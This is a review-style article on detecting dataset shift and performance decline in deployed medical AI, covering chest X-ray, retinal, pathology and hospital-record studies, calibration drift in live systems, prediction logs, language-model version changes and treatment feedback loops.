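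The alarm could still be useful, because Covid-19 was not one of the 14 findings and a radiology department would want to know that its model was receiving images of a disease it had no category for. An average over 14 findings can also hide a fall in one of them. When the researchers deliberately changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores shifted by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings shifted more. Tracking every finding separately would catch more of these changes, but the researchers found the results very noisy. A change in how radiologists wrote their reports could also have affected the software's labels and therefore the AUROC.

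In this replay, the alarm came after Covid-19 patients had had their X-rays, and the changes were obvious to radiologists without any test. The design also detects only recent change. The two periods it compares move forward together, so a drift that is small over two months might never cause an alarm, however large it became over several years.

### How many images, and of which patients

The researchers then created smaller shifts. They compared 4,000 reference images with another 4,000, after replacing 5% to 50% of the second set with images from one group, such as men or patients over 65. The AUROC again stayed fairly stable in most of these comparisons, while the image and output tests became more likely to detect a shift as it grew.

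The combined test needed a large sample to detect an increase in male patients. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected the increase once the researchers had replaced 40% of the images with images of men. If about half the patients were men to begin with, that raises their share to about 70%. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the researchers replaced half the images. The Covid-19 test succeeded with 500 images, probably because that change was much larger. The dataset averages about 4,000 usable images per month of the study, so even this large hospital system would need about a month to collect the larger sample. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need more than six months.

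Sensitivity also differed between groups of patients. The combined test detected the shift when the researchers replaced 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18–35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. Part of this difference arises because a replacement of a given size raises a group's share less when the group is already large. The 5% replacement raised young adults' share from 6% to about 11%, and the 30% replacement raised older patients' share from 62% to about 73%, so the test needed a change of about 5 percentage points for younger patients and 11 for older ones. Rarity does not fully explain the differences between groups, because the test detected an increase in inpatients, who were 57% of patients, more easily than an increase in outpatients, who were 19%. Kore and colleagues could not find the cause. They call the pattern a hint of inequity, since a hospital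 might learn of changes affecting some groups much later than others. They could not test for differences by ethnicity because Trillium does not record it.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) includes ethnicity in its analysis of 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. The researchers trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and measured its sensitivity, the share of cases serious enough to refer to a specialist that it caught. Sensitivity was 0.79 for Indian patients, 0.66 for Latin American patients, 0.54 for white patients and 0.50 for Native American patients, although the last figure comes from only 261 images. If a clinic's patients changed from mostly one group to mostly another, the model could miss more disease, and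 checks on single images would not detect the change because each photograph would still be of a familiar kind.

The researchers staged extreme versions of such shifts, in which all the new images came from one group. Their best detector was a second neural network that learns to tell new images from old ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two sets must differ. The number of new images it needed varied enormously:

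| Staged shift | New images for training the detector | New images for the test | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Only photographs of merely adequate quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Only female patients | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

Human experts can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, which may be why the shift in sex was so hard to detect. The detector found a shift to only Asian patients or only patients of African descent with 500 training images, but it needed about 2,000 to find a shift to only Latin American patients, because they already made up about 70% of the dataset.

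An easily detected shift was not always clearly harmful. In patients with other eye diseases, the model's referral decisions were less accurate than in patients without them (90% compared with 94%), but it caught a larger share of referable retinopathy (82% compared with 58%). A clinic that cares most about missed cases might consider this shift an improvement. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift doesn't necessarily reduce performance. They recommend that manufacturers treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and they don't think detecting shifts is enough on its own to monitor a model.

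### When input monitoring adds safety

Kore and colleagues regard performance monitoring as essential and ask what input monitoring can add to it. Their answer depends on the outcome labels:

| Situation | What input monitoring adds |
|---|---|
| Labels arrive too late or cost too much to collect regularly | A signal that it is time to measure performance again |
| Timely labels show that performance has changed | A possible explanation, but no extra safety |
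| Performance looks stable, but staff label only a sample of cases | A warning that the sample may no longer represent the patients |
| Performance looks stable, but software produces the labels | A warning that the labels may have become unreliable |
| Performance looks stable, and the labels are assumed to be perfect | A better understanding of the model, but no extra safety |

They illustrate the problem of sampled labels with a triage model. The hospital will use it only if no more than 10% of its alerts are false. Nine patients in ten are men, so each month staff review 90 alerts for men and 10 for women. They find that 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, or 9% overall. Then the population changes, and nine patients in ten are women. If staff continue to review 90 alerts for men and 10 for women, they still measure 9%. But at the same error rates, 100 typical alerts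 now include 18 false ones among the 90 for women and 0.8 among the 10 for men, or about 19%.

The paper gives these figures as 9.8% and 23%, which appear to be ratios of false alerts to correct ones. The argument still holds, because the true share of false alerts has risen above the hospital's limit and the monthly review cannot detect this.

This is a good argument for checking the inputs, but not necessarily for analysing images. The hospital already records each patient's sex, so a simple count would reveal the change sooner and with less work than an MMD test on thousands of X-rays. Image analysis is more useful for differences that nobody records, such as a new scanner setting. The experiments did not directly test any of the situations in which Kore and colleagues say input monitoring adds safety, nor did they show that an input alarm led anyone to discover a loss of performance that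 the usual checks had missed.

### Alarms about changes that do no harm

The strongest evidence against relying on input alarms is a study from October 2026. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, constructed changes that could not affect a model's predictions and then checked whether monitoring raised an alarm. They used two publicly available networks that read chest X-rays. Just before its last step, each network describes an image with 1,024 numbers, called its representation. The last step multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to produce the outputs:

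outputs = W × representation + b

Some changes to the representation cancel out in this sum. Suppose a much smaller network represents an image with two numbers and adds them to get its score. An image with the numbers 3 and 2 scores 5. If the first number rises by 10 and the second falls by 10, the numbers become 13 and −8, but the score is still 5. A test on the two numbers would detect a large change even though the patient's prediction is the same.

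The real networks have 18 outputs, seven of which are inactive. The representation can move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting the 11 active outputs. The researchers took the direction in which ordinary images vary most, removed the part that would affect the outputs, and shifted the representations of 2,000 images along what remained. They tested shifts of three sizes in both networks, and no output changed by more than a trillionth.

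An MMD test gave an alarm for all six changes when run on a 64-number summary of the representation, but for none when run on the outputs. As measured by the test, the changes were no larger than those caused by ordinary alterations to an image, such as blurring. The researchers also made changes entirely outside the 64-number summary, and the representation test detected none of them. This kind of monitor can therefore react to changes that don't matter and miss others completely.

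They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a blocked-out centre, each at three strengths. Across both networks, representation monitoring raised an alarm in 97% of cases and output monitoring in 52%. With unaltered images, each method raised at most two alarms in 30 tests, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

Whether 97% is better than 52% depends on how many of the altered images led to worse predictions. Badea and colleagues measured prediction quality mainly with the Brier score, where higher is worse. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not. They tested how well each monitor's reading predicted the rise in the Brier score for a kind of alteration and a network that were both left out of the fitting. Guessing the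 average rise gave a typical error of 0.0148. Using the change in the average predicted probability reduced the error to 0.0068, while the two representation measures gave errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, no better than the guess.

The order of the monitors changed in a secondary analysis that measured harm as a loss of AUROC. Predictions based on the representation MMD had 43% less error than the simple guess, while those based on the change in average probability had 63% more. One reason may be that a general rise in predicted probabilities damages calibration more than ranking. The best monitor therefore seems to depend on which kind of error a hospital most needs to avoid.

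The protocol required an average AUROC of at least 0.75, but the two networks scored 0.733 and 0.714. It had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and limited their claims. The result for the six harmless changes does not depend on the networks' quality, because it follows from the arithmetic of the last step. The results on predicting harm could well differ with better networks.

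To address this, the researchers repeated the work in an exploratory analysis of two further networks, which scored 0.765 and 0.772. Representation monitoring again flagged all six harmless changes, and output monitoring flagged none. This time the representation measures also predicted a rise in the Brier score, which means worse predictions, better than the simple guess did, though less well than the change in average probability. The researchers also made six direct changes to the outputs. The four largest raised the Brier score, and output monitoring caught all four, while representation monitoring caught none of them.

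Real scanners can produce the same mismatch. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. The model compares an image with two short descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue, and chooses the better match. The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of those two hospitals and compared them with the reference:

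| Measure | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Image change by MMD, as a multiple of normal variation | About 25 | About 25 |
| Image change by Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of normal variation | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | About +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The images had changed about as much at both hospitals by one measure, and twice as much at the Philips hospital as at the Hamamatsu hospital by another. Yet the model became far worse at the Hamamatsu hospital and slightly better at the Philips one. An input monitor would have raised an alarm at both, and the size of the measured change would not have shown where the model had become worse.

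The model's confidence did distinguish the two hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.6, while predictions of 0.53 and 0.47 give 0.06. At the Hamamatsu hospital, the predictions were closer to 0.5, and those for tumours and normal tissue overlapped.

This supports output monitoring, but less strongly than 40 independent batches would, because all the batches came from two hospitals and so provide effectively only two comparisons. Half the images in every batch showed tumours, so differences in prevalence could not affect the results. In a working laboratory, a change in the proportion of samples with tumours could alter the average confidence too. Confidence also cannot reveal pure concept drift.

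Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check scanner settings, image processing and where the images are coming from if the representation has changed but the outputs have not. They recommend that staff consider recalibrating the model or returning to an older version only if the outputs, outcome labels or a rule agreed in advance also indicate a problem. This seems sensible, because input monitoring can then help staff find a cause faster without every change being treated as a model failure.

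### Identifying the kind of shift

Even when a shift is harmful, the right repair depends on its type. If a disease has become more common, adjusting the predicted probabilities may be enough. If a hospital has bought a new scanner, the same adjustment can make the model worse, and engineers may need to standardise the images or retrain the model. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, a paper from the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, propose a method for distinguishing these cases without new outcome labels:

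1. Compare both the model's outputs and a numerical description of the images with the reference data. If neither differs, report no shift.
2. If there is a difference, use the outputs to estimate how common the disease now is.
3. Resample the reference data to give them the same prevalence.
4. Compare the images again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
5. If the images still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again, and if their difference has disappeared, report a change in prevalence as well.

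The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs by changing the mix of scanners, hospitals, sexes and diagnoses. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. When both the share of women and the prevalence of disease changed, it correctly identified 75% of these combined shifts.

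With 1,000 chest X-rays, image monitoring detected every staged change in the mix of sexes or scanners, but only 65% of cases in which the prevalence of pneumonia rose from 4% to 20%. Output monitoring was better at detecting changes in prevalence and worse at detecting the others. Using both detected nearly all the changes.

These results also suggest that the number of images needed to detect a shift varies between settings. Roschewitz and colleagues could reliably detect a fall in the share of women from 51% to 25% with 1,000 chest X-rays. In the Mississauga data, a change of probably similar size went undetected with 500 images but was detected with 4,000. The way software turns an image into numbers may explain some of this difference. The most effective network in the MICCAI study was trained on everyday photographs without labels, and it detected subtle shifts better than networks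 trained to recognise particular categories.

The method assumes that any shift is a prevalence shift, a covariate shift or a mixture of the two. It cannot report concept drift, so it could report no shift, or the wrong kind, when the meaning of the images has changed. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, so staff would still need to check equipment records and patient numbers before choosing a fix.

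### Replaying hospital records

Hospital records change in other ways, because doctors decide which tests to order and administrators decide how to code the results. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients in the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs that include laboratory results, blood transfusions and admission details.

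The researchers applied an MMD test to the model's outputs to detect shifts. They chose this combination after comparing several detectors on artificial changes to the data. The method needs no outcome labels, but because it monitors outputs, its results provide little evidence about analyzing the inputs directly.

They examined three laboratory changes:

- **BNP**, a blood test used to diagnose heart failure. One hospital changed how many of these tests it did, and the monitor detected a shift.
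- **D-dimer**, a blood test that helps to rule out clots. The same hospital also changed how many of these it did, and the monitor again detected a shift.
- **Troponin**, a marker of damage to the heart. Two hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity version in February 2015, and the monitor detected no shift.

The BNP and D-dimer shifts occurred in 2015 and 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which test changed in which year. Both shifts coincided with worse predictions for some patients. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for people with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for people with digestive disease after the D-dimer change. Some of these groups may have been small, and the published error margins seem to reflect repeated training of the model more than the number of patients. Still, this is better evidence for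 label-free monitoring than the Covid-19 X-rays, because here an alarm coincided with a measured loss of performance.

The troponin result is harder to interpret, because the switch to a more sensitive test is a standard example of concept drift. The model had 91 inputs and may have relied so little on troponin that its predictions hardly changed, in which case the monitor was right not to raise an alarm. But output monitoring would also raise no alarm if the only change was in patients' actual risk at a given score, so we cannot tell which happened.

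In the Covid-19 data, detecting a shift depended on the length of the period tested. When the researchers compared all the pandemic data with the pre-pandemic data, they found no shift. They then replayed the records day by day, testing the most recent 14 days each time, and found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The longer period probably diluted a short, sharp change.

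The researchers also used alarms to decide when to retrain the model. When they replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020, this drift-triggered updating did better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. It worked best when they tested 1,000 hospital stays for a shift, required a p-value below 0.01, and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. Training for too long made the model forget what it had learned from earlier patients and fit the recent ones too closely.

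The size of the improvement is unclear. The paper reports that drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored no more than 0.56, which is close to chance. But elsewhere in the paper, the model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020 for the five groups of diagnoses whose results the text gives. The 0.44 may be a misprint, and it would be unwise to use it to estimate what updating can achieve. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months on which they judged the result, which would make any gain look larger than a hospital should expect.

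Drift-triggered updating still requires outcome labels. The monitor can raise an alarm without them, but the model can't learn the new relation between inputs and deaths until the hospital knows which patients died. For this model the wait is only two weeks, about as long as the window the monitor uses, so a hospital could measure performance almost as quickly as it could detect a shift in the outputs. The advantage of a label-free alarm would be much greater for an outcome that takes months to confirm.

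A change in administrative codes can also affect a model. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) examined 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. In 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The study grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, to make them comparable.

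The grouping did not remove the break. Some chapters became more common after the change and others less common, apparently because the new system places certain diagnoses and procedures in different chapters. The links between some chapters and death also changed, while the overall death rate stayed about the same. Fernández-Narro trained a separate model on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested every model on all 12 years. The models generally did best on years from the same side of the coding change as their training data.

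A statistical comparison of the inputs, without outcome labels, also divided the years into two groups that roughly matched the pattern in the models' performance. The match was statistically significant for nearly every performance measure. But it rests on one large change in one hospital, and with only 12 years to compare, any measure that changed abruptly at about the same time would have produced a similar match. The database also disguises dates to protect patients' privacy, so an admission can appear up to a year early or late, and the break in the data shows up around 2014 instead of 2015. Repeating the analysis with the original three-year groups gave the same main conclusions.

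The study gives good reason to check data before training a model on many years of records. It is less useful as a test of live monitoring, because hospitals knew about the switch to ICD-10 well in advance. They also usually finalise diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, so a model that warns staff during a patient's stay about the risk of death could not rely on them. For a planned change like this, testing the model on recoded data before the switch would protect patients better than waiting for an alarm.

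### No patient's care was changed

All of these results come from stored data, so no doctor or nurse received an alarm while treating a patient, nobody switched off or repaired a model in use, and no patient's care changed. The studies can show that software detects certain shifts, and sometimes that a model performed worse at the same time, but not that monitoring prevents harm.

The detection rates also depend on which shifts the researchers chose. The 97% in the study of altered X-rays is a share of 30 alterations at strengths the researchers set, not of the changes a radiology department meets in a typical year. A hospital needs to know how often harmful shifts occur to estimate how often an alarm would be worth investigating. If it tests its data once a week at the 5% significance level, it can expect about 2.6 false alarms a year. If a harmful shift occurs once every two years and the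 test always catches it, there will be about five false alarms for every useful one. Alarms about real but harmless changes would add to that number, and the pathology and chest X-ray studies suggest such changes could be common.

A replay also leaves out the work that follows an alarm. Kore and colleagues note that there is not yet a trustworthy automated way to identify the cause of a drift, so someone would have to search through scanner settings, laboratory policies and patient records. A replay shows when the test detects the change, but patients remain at risk until staff have found the cause and corrected it.

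A replay also leaves out how a model in use can change its own inputs and outcome labels, as when a sepsis alert prompts more tests. After retraining, a model may suddenly give patients different scores from those it gave similar patients before. In the Toronto replay, the researchers could update the model as often as they liked without any clinician having to decide whether to trust the new scores.

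## Deployed systems followed over time

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems after they went live in one large healthcare organisation, using routine records that covered 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the models during that time or changed their inputs, alert thresholds or purpose. Any change in measured performance therefore came from the data, the patients or the way staff worked.

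### Four models that nobody changed

The systems did different jobs, and their outcome labels arrived at very different speeds:

- **System A** predicts whether a ward patient will move to intensive care within 24 hours. Labels take one to three days.
- **System B** predicts sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. Labels take 3 to 14 days.
- **System C** helps specialists in outpatient clinics reach a diagnosis. Labels take two to eight weeks.
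- **System D** uses CT and MRI scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Labels take 7 to 30 days.

Kopanitsa compared each system's results before deployment with those from its first six months in use and from the months after that:

| System | AUROC before | AUROC, first six months | AUROC later | Slope before | Slope, first six months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
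| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the calibration slopes of Systems A and B fell by 0.13, which is too much to attribute to chance. An AUROC check would have raised little concern over the same period, because each system's AUROC fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error.

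By the later period, System A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from one fitted line, as in the equation given earlier, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, and patients with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%. Overestimating risk wastes staff time, and underestimating it leaves some sick patients without attention. These errors have little effect on how the model ranks patients, because those with the 80% prediction are still much sicker than those with the 5% prediction.

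This is also why calibration tends to fail before the AUROC falls. The AUROC falls only when a fault gives enough sick patients lower risk scores than healthy ones, which takes a larger or more uneven change.

System D showed the opposite pattern. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest fall of the four, while its calibration slope moved least. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drift is the early and dominant failure, which fits Systems A and B well but not System D. A hospital that checked only calibration would probably have been late to notice System D's decline.

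### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa also measured operational signals, such as the share of missing inputs and the delay before results arrive. These signals describe the flow of data and are available as soon as the model runs. The next table shows how strongly they, and changes in the patients, were associated with a falling calibration slope. Each number is the change in the slope, in standard deviations, that accompanies a rise of one standard deviation in the signal.

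| Signal | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delay in data arriving | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

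In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff complete as they work. A likely explanation for the effect on calibration is that missing values are related to a patient's risk. In the training data, a patient without a lactate result was usually one whose doctor saw no reason to test. If the laboratory becomes slower, a patient whose blood sample is waiting in a queue has no lactate result either. The model gives both patients a low score, so the low-scoring group contains more sick people than before and the calibration slope falls below 1. The patients' ages and sexes have not changed, so a check on demographics would not detect the problem.

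Kopanitsa describes three ways in which the systems failed:

- **Silent calibration failure.** The model still ranks patients well but gives them the wrong risks, so the wrong number of patients cross the alert threshold.
- **Decline through changes in work.** Staff record or deliver data differently, and the model gets worse although the patients are much the same.
- **Late discovery.** Missing and late data are visible at once, but the organisation waits for outcome labels before it acts. This mattered most for Systems C and D, whose labels took weeks.

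These results are more favourable to input monitoring than the imaging experiments were, and the useful checks are simple. A hospital can count empty fields and compare timestamps without outcome labels or a kernel test. It is unclear how much warning these checks would give. Kopanitsa reports that operational signals changed before or alongside calibration, but does not give a lead time in weeks, an alarm threshold or a false alarm rate.

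The results also call for caution because one author produced them in one organisation, and outsiders can't easily check them while the systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted. The results are associations, and because missing data and miscalibration both grew over the period, they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The pooled analysis partly addresses this by allowing for a steady trend over time. If Kopanitsa used monthly figures, each system had only 18 to 24 data points for five or six signals, and the published margins of error look narrow for so little data. Kopanitsa also did not ask clinicians how much miscalibration would matter to them.

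Kopanitsa suggests that fragility may be a structural property of clinical AI, whereas *High Time for Pathology AI* treats decline as a risk that may not materialise. It cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time, but warns against taking that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. The veterans' algorithm described earlier still caught about 48% of outcomes after four years, so decline is not inevitable on every measure.

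### Scores that fall as laboratory results age

A hospital needs a record of each prediction and the data behind it to see what happened to an individual patient, because monthly averages can't show this. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for such records, MedLog. Each entry holds the model's version, inputs and output and, where possible, what happened next. The 2026 version of the paper reports on four deployments.

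At the University Hospital of Bern, MedLog recorded a model called BEACON, which estimates every five minutes whether an intensive care patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. In 114 days it produced 223,840 records on 212 patients. Noori and colleagues examined the predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The low scores were badly wrong, since all these patients were about to deteriorate. Doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient, and the model had apparently learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of low risk.

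Bedside staff had little chance of noticing a misleading drop in the score, because a falling score triggers no alarm and looks like recovery to a nurse who checks it. The nurse could know otherwise only by asking how old the last lactate result was and how much the model relied on its age. Staff had reported the opposite problem, frequent alarms just after admission. The records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in a patient's first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, and the unit now withholds those alarms.

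The developers tested for this fault before deployment by resampling their test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had classed any moment with a missing blood pressure or lactate value as ambiguous and left it out of both training and testing. Results were likely to be old at those moments, so the test excluded most of the cases in which the fault could appear.

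The size of the effect is less certain than its existence because the figures compare different records instead of following the same patients as their results aged. Patients who go a day without a lactate test probably differ from the others in ways that also lower their scores.

Strictly speaking, this may not be drift, since the fault was probably there from the first day. The data used for validation differ from the data in use, and drift could widen that gap. If the unit decided to test lactate less often, more patients would have old results and get falsely low scores. A daily count of patients whose last lactate is over 12 hours old would show the change at once. Input monitoring catches laboratory changes in practice, as it did when the Israeli provider Clalit switched test kits.

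A similar gap appeared in Ho Chi Minh City, where researchers tried a model that detects severe tetanus from a finger sensor. Its alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because most of its training data came from studies of the first five days in hospital and included little of the recovery period. The researchers tried it on only 15 patients, too few to confirm this explanation.

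The Bern records also show that monitoring small groups can be noisy. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. Noori and colleagues tracked this gap over 18-day periods with a CUSUM chart. In early February 2026 the gap reached 0.31, and the chart rose to 0.231, just above its warning limit of 0.225, then fell back. They attribute the spike to small numbers, which seems right, as the study included only 64 women. The warning limit was also weakly supported, because they had estimated normal variation from only the first two periods.

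BEACON may also influence the data it depends on. The chance that a patient had a lactate test was 74% in the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% at comparison times from the same patients' stays. After allowing for the time since the last test, patients were tested at 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). Doctors may have been checking whether the alarm was right, or they may equally have seen for themselves that the patient was getting worse and would have ordered the test anyway.

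If the alarms do prompt tests, they create a feedback loop. Each alarm leads to a fresh lactate result, which gives the model current data for that patient. Without an alarm, a patient may go untested, and the score falls further as the last result ages, making an alarm even less likely. The model would appear to work well if monitoring covered only patients with alarms.

### Missed appointments in New York

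The largest MedLog deployment was at Mount Sinai in New York, where a model from Epic Systems predicts whether patients will miss their appointments. Schedulers may use the score to overbook a clinic or decide whom to call. Between May and December 2025, MedLog collected 2.9 million records on about 791,000 patients. The model was never very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.646. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points from the usual 19%, and the AUROC fell by up to 0.084, to roughly 0.56.

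That is a large loss for a model already close to chance, but the resulting harm is an empty slot or a crowded waiting room. The clinic can anticipate the problem from a weather forecast, without a drift detector, and the shift ends with the storm. Retraining the model on storm days could make it worse for the rest of the year.

The same records contain a larger error that an overall check would almost certainly miss. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their visit, but 58.5% did. Evening visits made up 0.07% of predictions, and 42% of them were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times. A clinic can reasonably ignore a scheduling error that affects so few people, but an error of the same size would be unacceptable in an intensive care unit if it affected the patients closest to collapse.

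### Language models and version changes

The models described so far estimate risk from measurements. Hospitals now also use large language models, which read and write free text. These complicate monitoring because their inputs are hard to summarise in a distribution and because a supplier may change the model itself.

A university health system in San Diego uses a language model to help complete a government report on the quality of sepsis care. The report requires a 63-step review of each patient's chart, which staff have traditionally done by hand. The model answers each question seven times for a given section of the notes, and the system takes the majority answer. Over three months, agreement between the answers averaged 95.4%. It was 98.9% on whether the patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state, and 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which takes interpretation.

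These figures measure how consistent the model's answers are. A model that misreads a note can give the same wrong answer seven times, so 95.4% is not a measure of accuracy. Noori and colleagues saw no evidence of data shift over the three months, but the model was needed for only 48 patients, about 16 a month, which is too few to rule out anything but a very large change.

The San Diego system runs a model with openly available weights on a private cloud server, so the model should change only when the hospital decides to change it. A hospital that uses a provider's online service may not have this control. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in a model's behaviour caused by the provider's unannounced updates. This drift can occur even when every input stays the same.

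The best-known examples involve older versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that the name covered several different models, and that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers repeated a radiology examination several months later. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would have changed if the examination had been repeated the same day, since language models often vary from one attempt to the next. Developers kept reusing names after these versions, and the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that scores varied between releases of the same named model, including two versions of Claude 3.5 from 2024.

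Changes in how reports are written can also affect a model's performance. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* compared models on reports from several hospitals. Results were fairly stable for simple tasks, such as spotting basic errors. Harder tasks, such as reasoning about the standard category for how suspicious a finding is, appeared more sensitive to each hospital's terminology and report structure. The study did not follow hospitals over time, but a new reporting template could plausibly have the same effect. It advises hospitals to consider freezing the model's version and re-testing before any upgrade.

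*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual idea of drift does not apply to these models. A sepsis model's current patients can be compared with the defined population it was trained on. A general language model, however, learned from a vast and often undisclosed collection of text, and most clinical tasks were unlike that text from the start, so there is no obvious reference data for a test such as MMD.

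Kellogg and colleagues propose instead to monitor abilities that several tools share. In their invented example, a hospital has three tools that summarise notes, and each leaves out information too rarely for a pattern to be visible. When staff pool the errors, they find that most occur in notes above a certain length, and one fix works for all three tools. The paper offers no hospital data to show that pooling works better, and it accepts that some high-risk uses would still need their own monitoring.

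A more immediate option is to test the model regularly with a fixed set of cases. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* compares these cases to the control samples that laboratories use to check their machines. Hospital staff often cannot see inside a supplier's model or reliably detect an unannounced version change, but they can ask it the same questions every week. If the answers change by more than the usual variation between attempts, the model or its instructions have changed.

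A fixed set of test cases cannot reveal a change in the hospital's notes, and a small set can miss rare faults. If a new version mishandles one case in 50, a panel of 50 typical cases has about a 36% chance of including none that it mishandles. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases. If performance is stable on the fixed cases but getting worse on the fresh ones, the notes or the patients have probably changed. If a second AI model grades the answers, that model can change too. Staff can check it by having it re-grade old cases that clinicians have already scored.

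### Models that spoil their own outcome labels

Performance monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, so a correct warning can be counted as an error if clinicians act on it and prevent the event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

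Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients will go into shock unless staff treat them early. A model flags 170 of every 1,000, including 80 of the 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents shock in half of the 80.

| Measure | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 80 of 170 | 40 of 170 |
| Unflagged patients who go into shock | 20 of 830 | 20 of 830 |
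| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Measured AUROC | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The model is as good as before and has spared 40 people from shock, but it appears worse on three measures. A more effective treatment would make it look even worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same pattern when they simulated successful treatment using a published model and real patient records. In another simulation, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the measured sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value and the measured positive predictive value about 65% lower.

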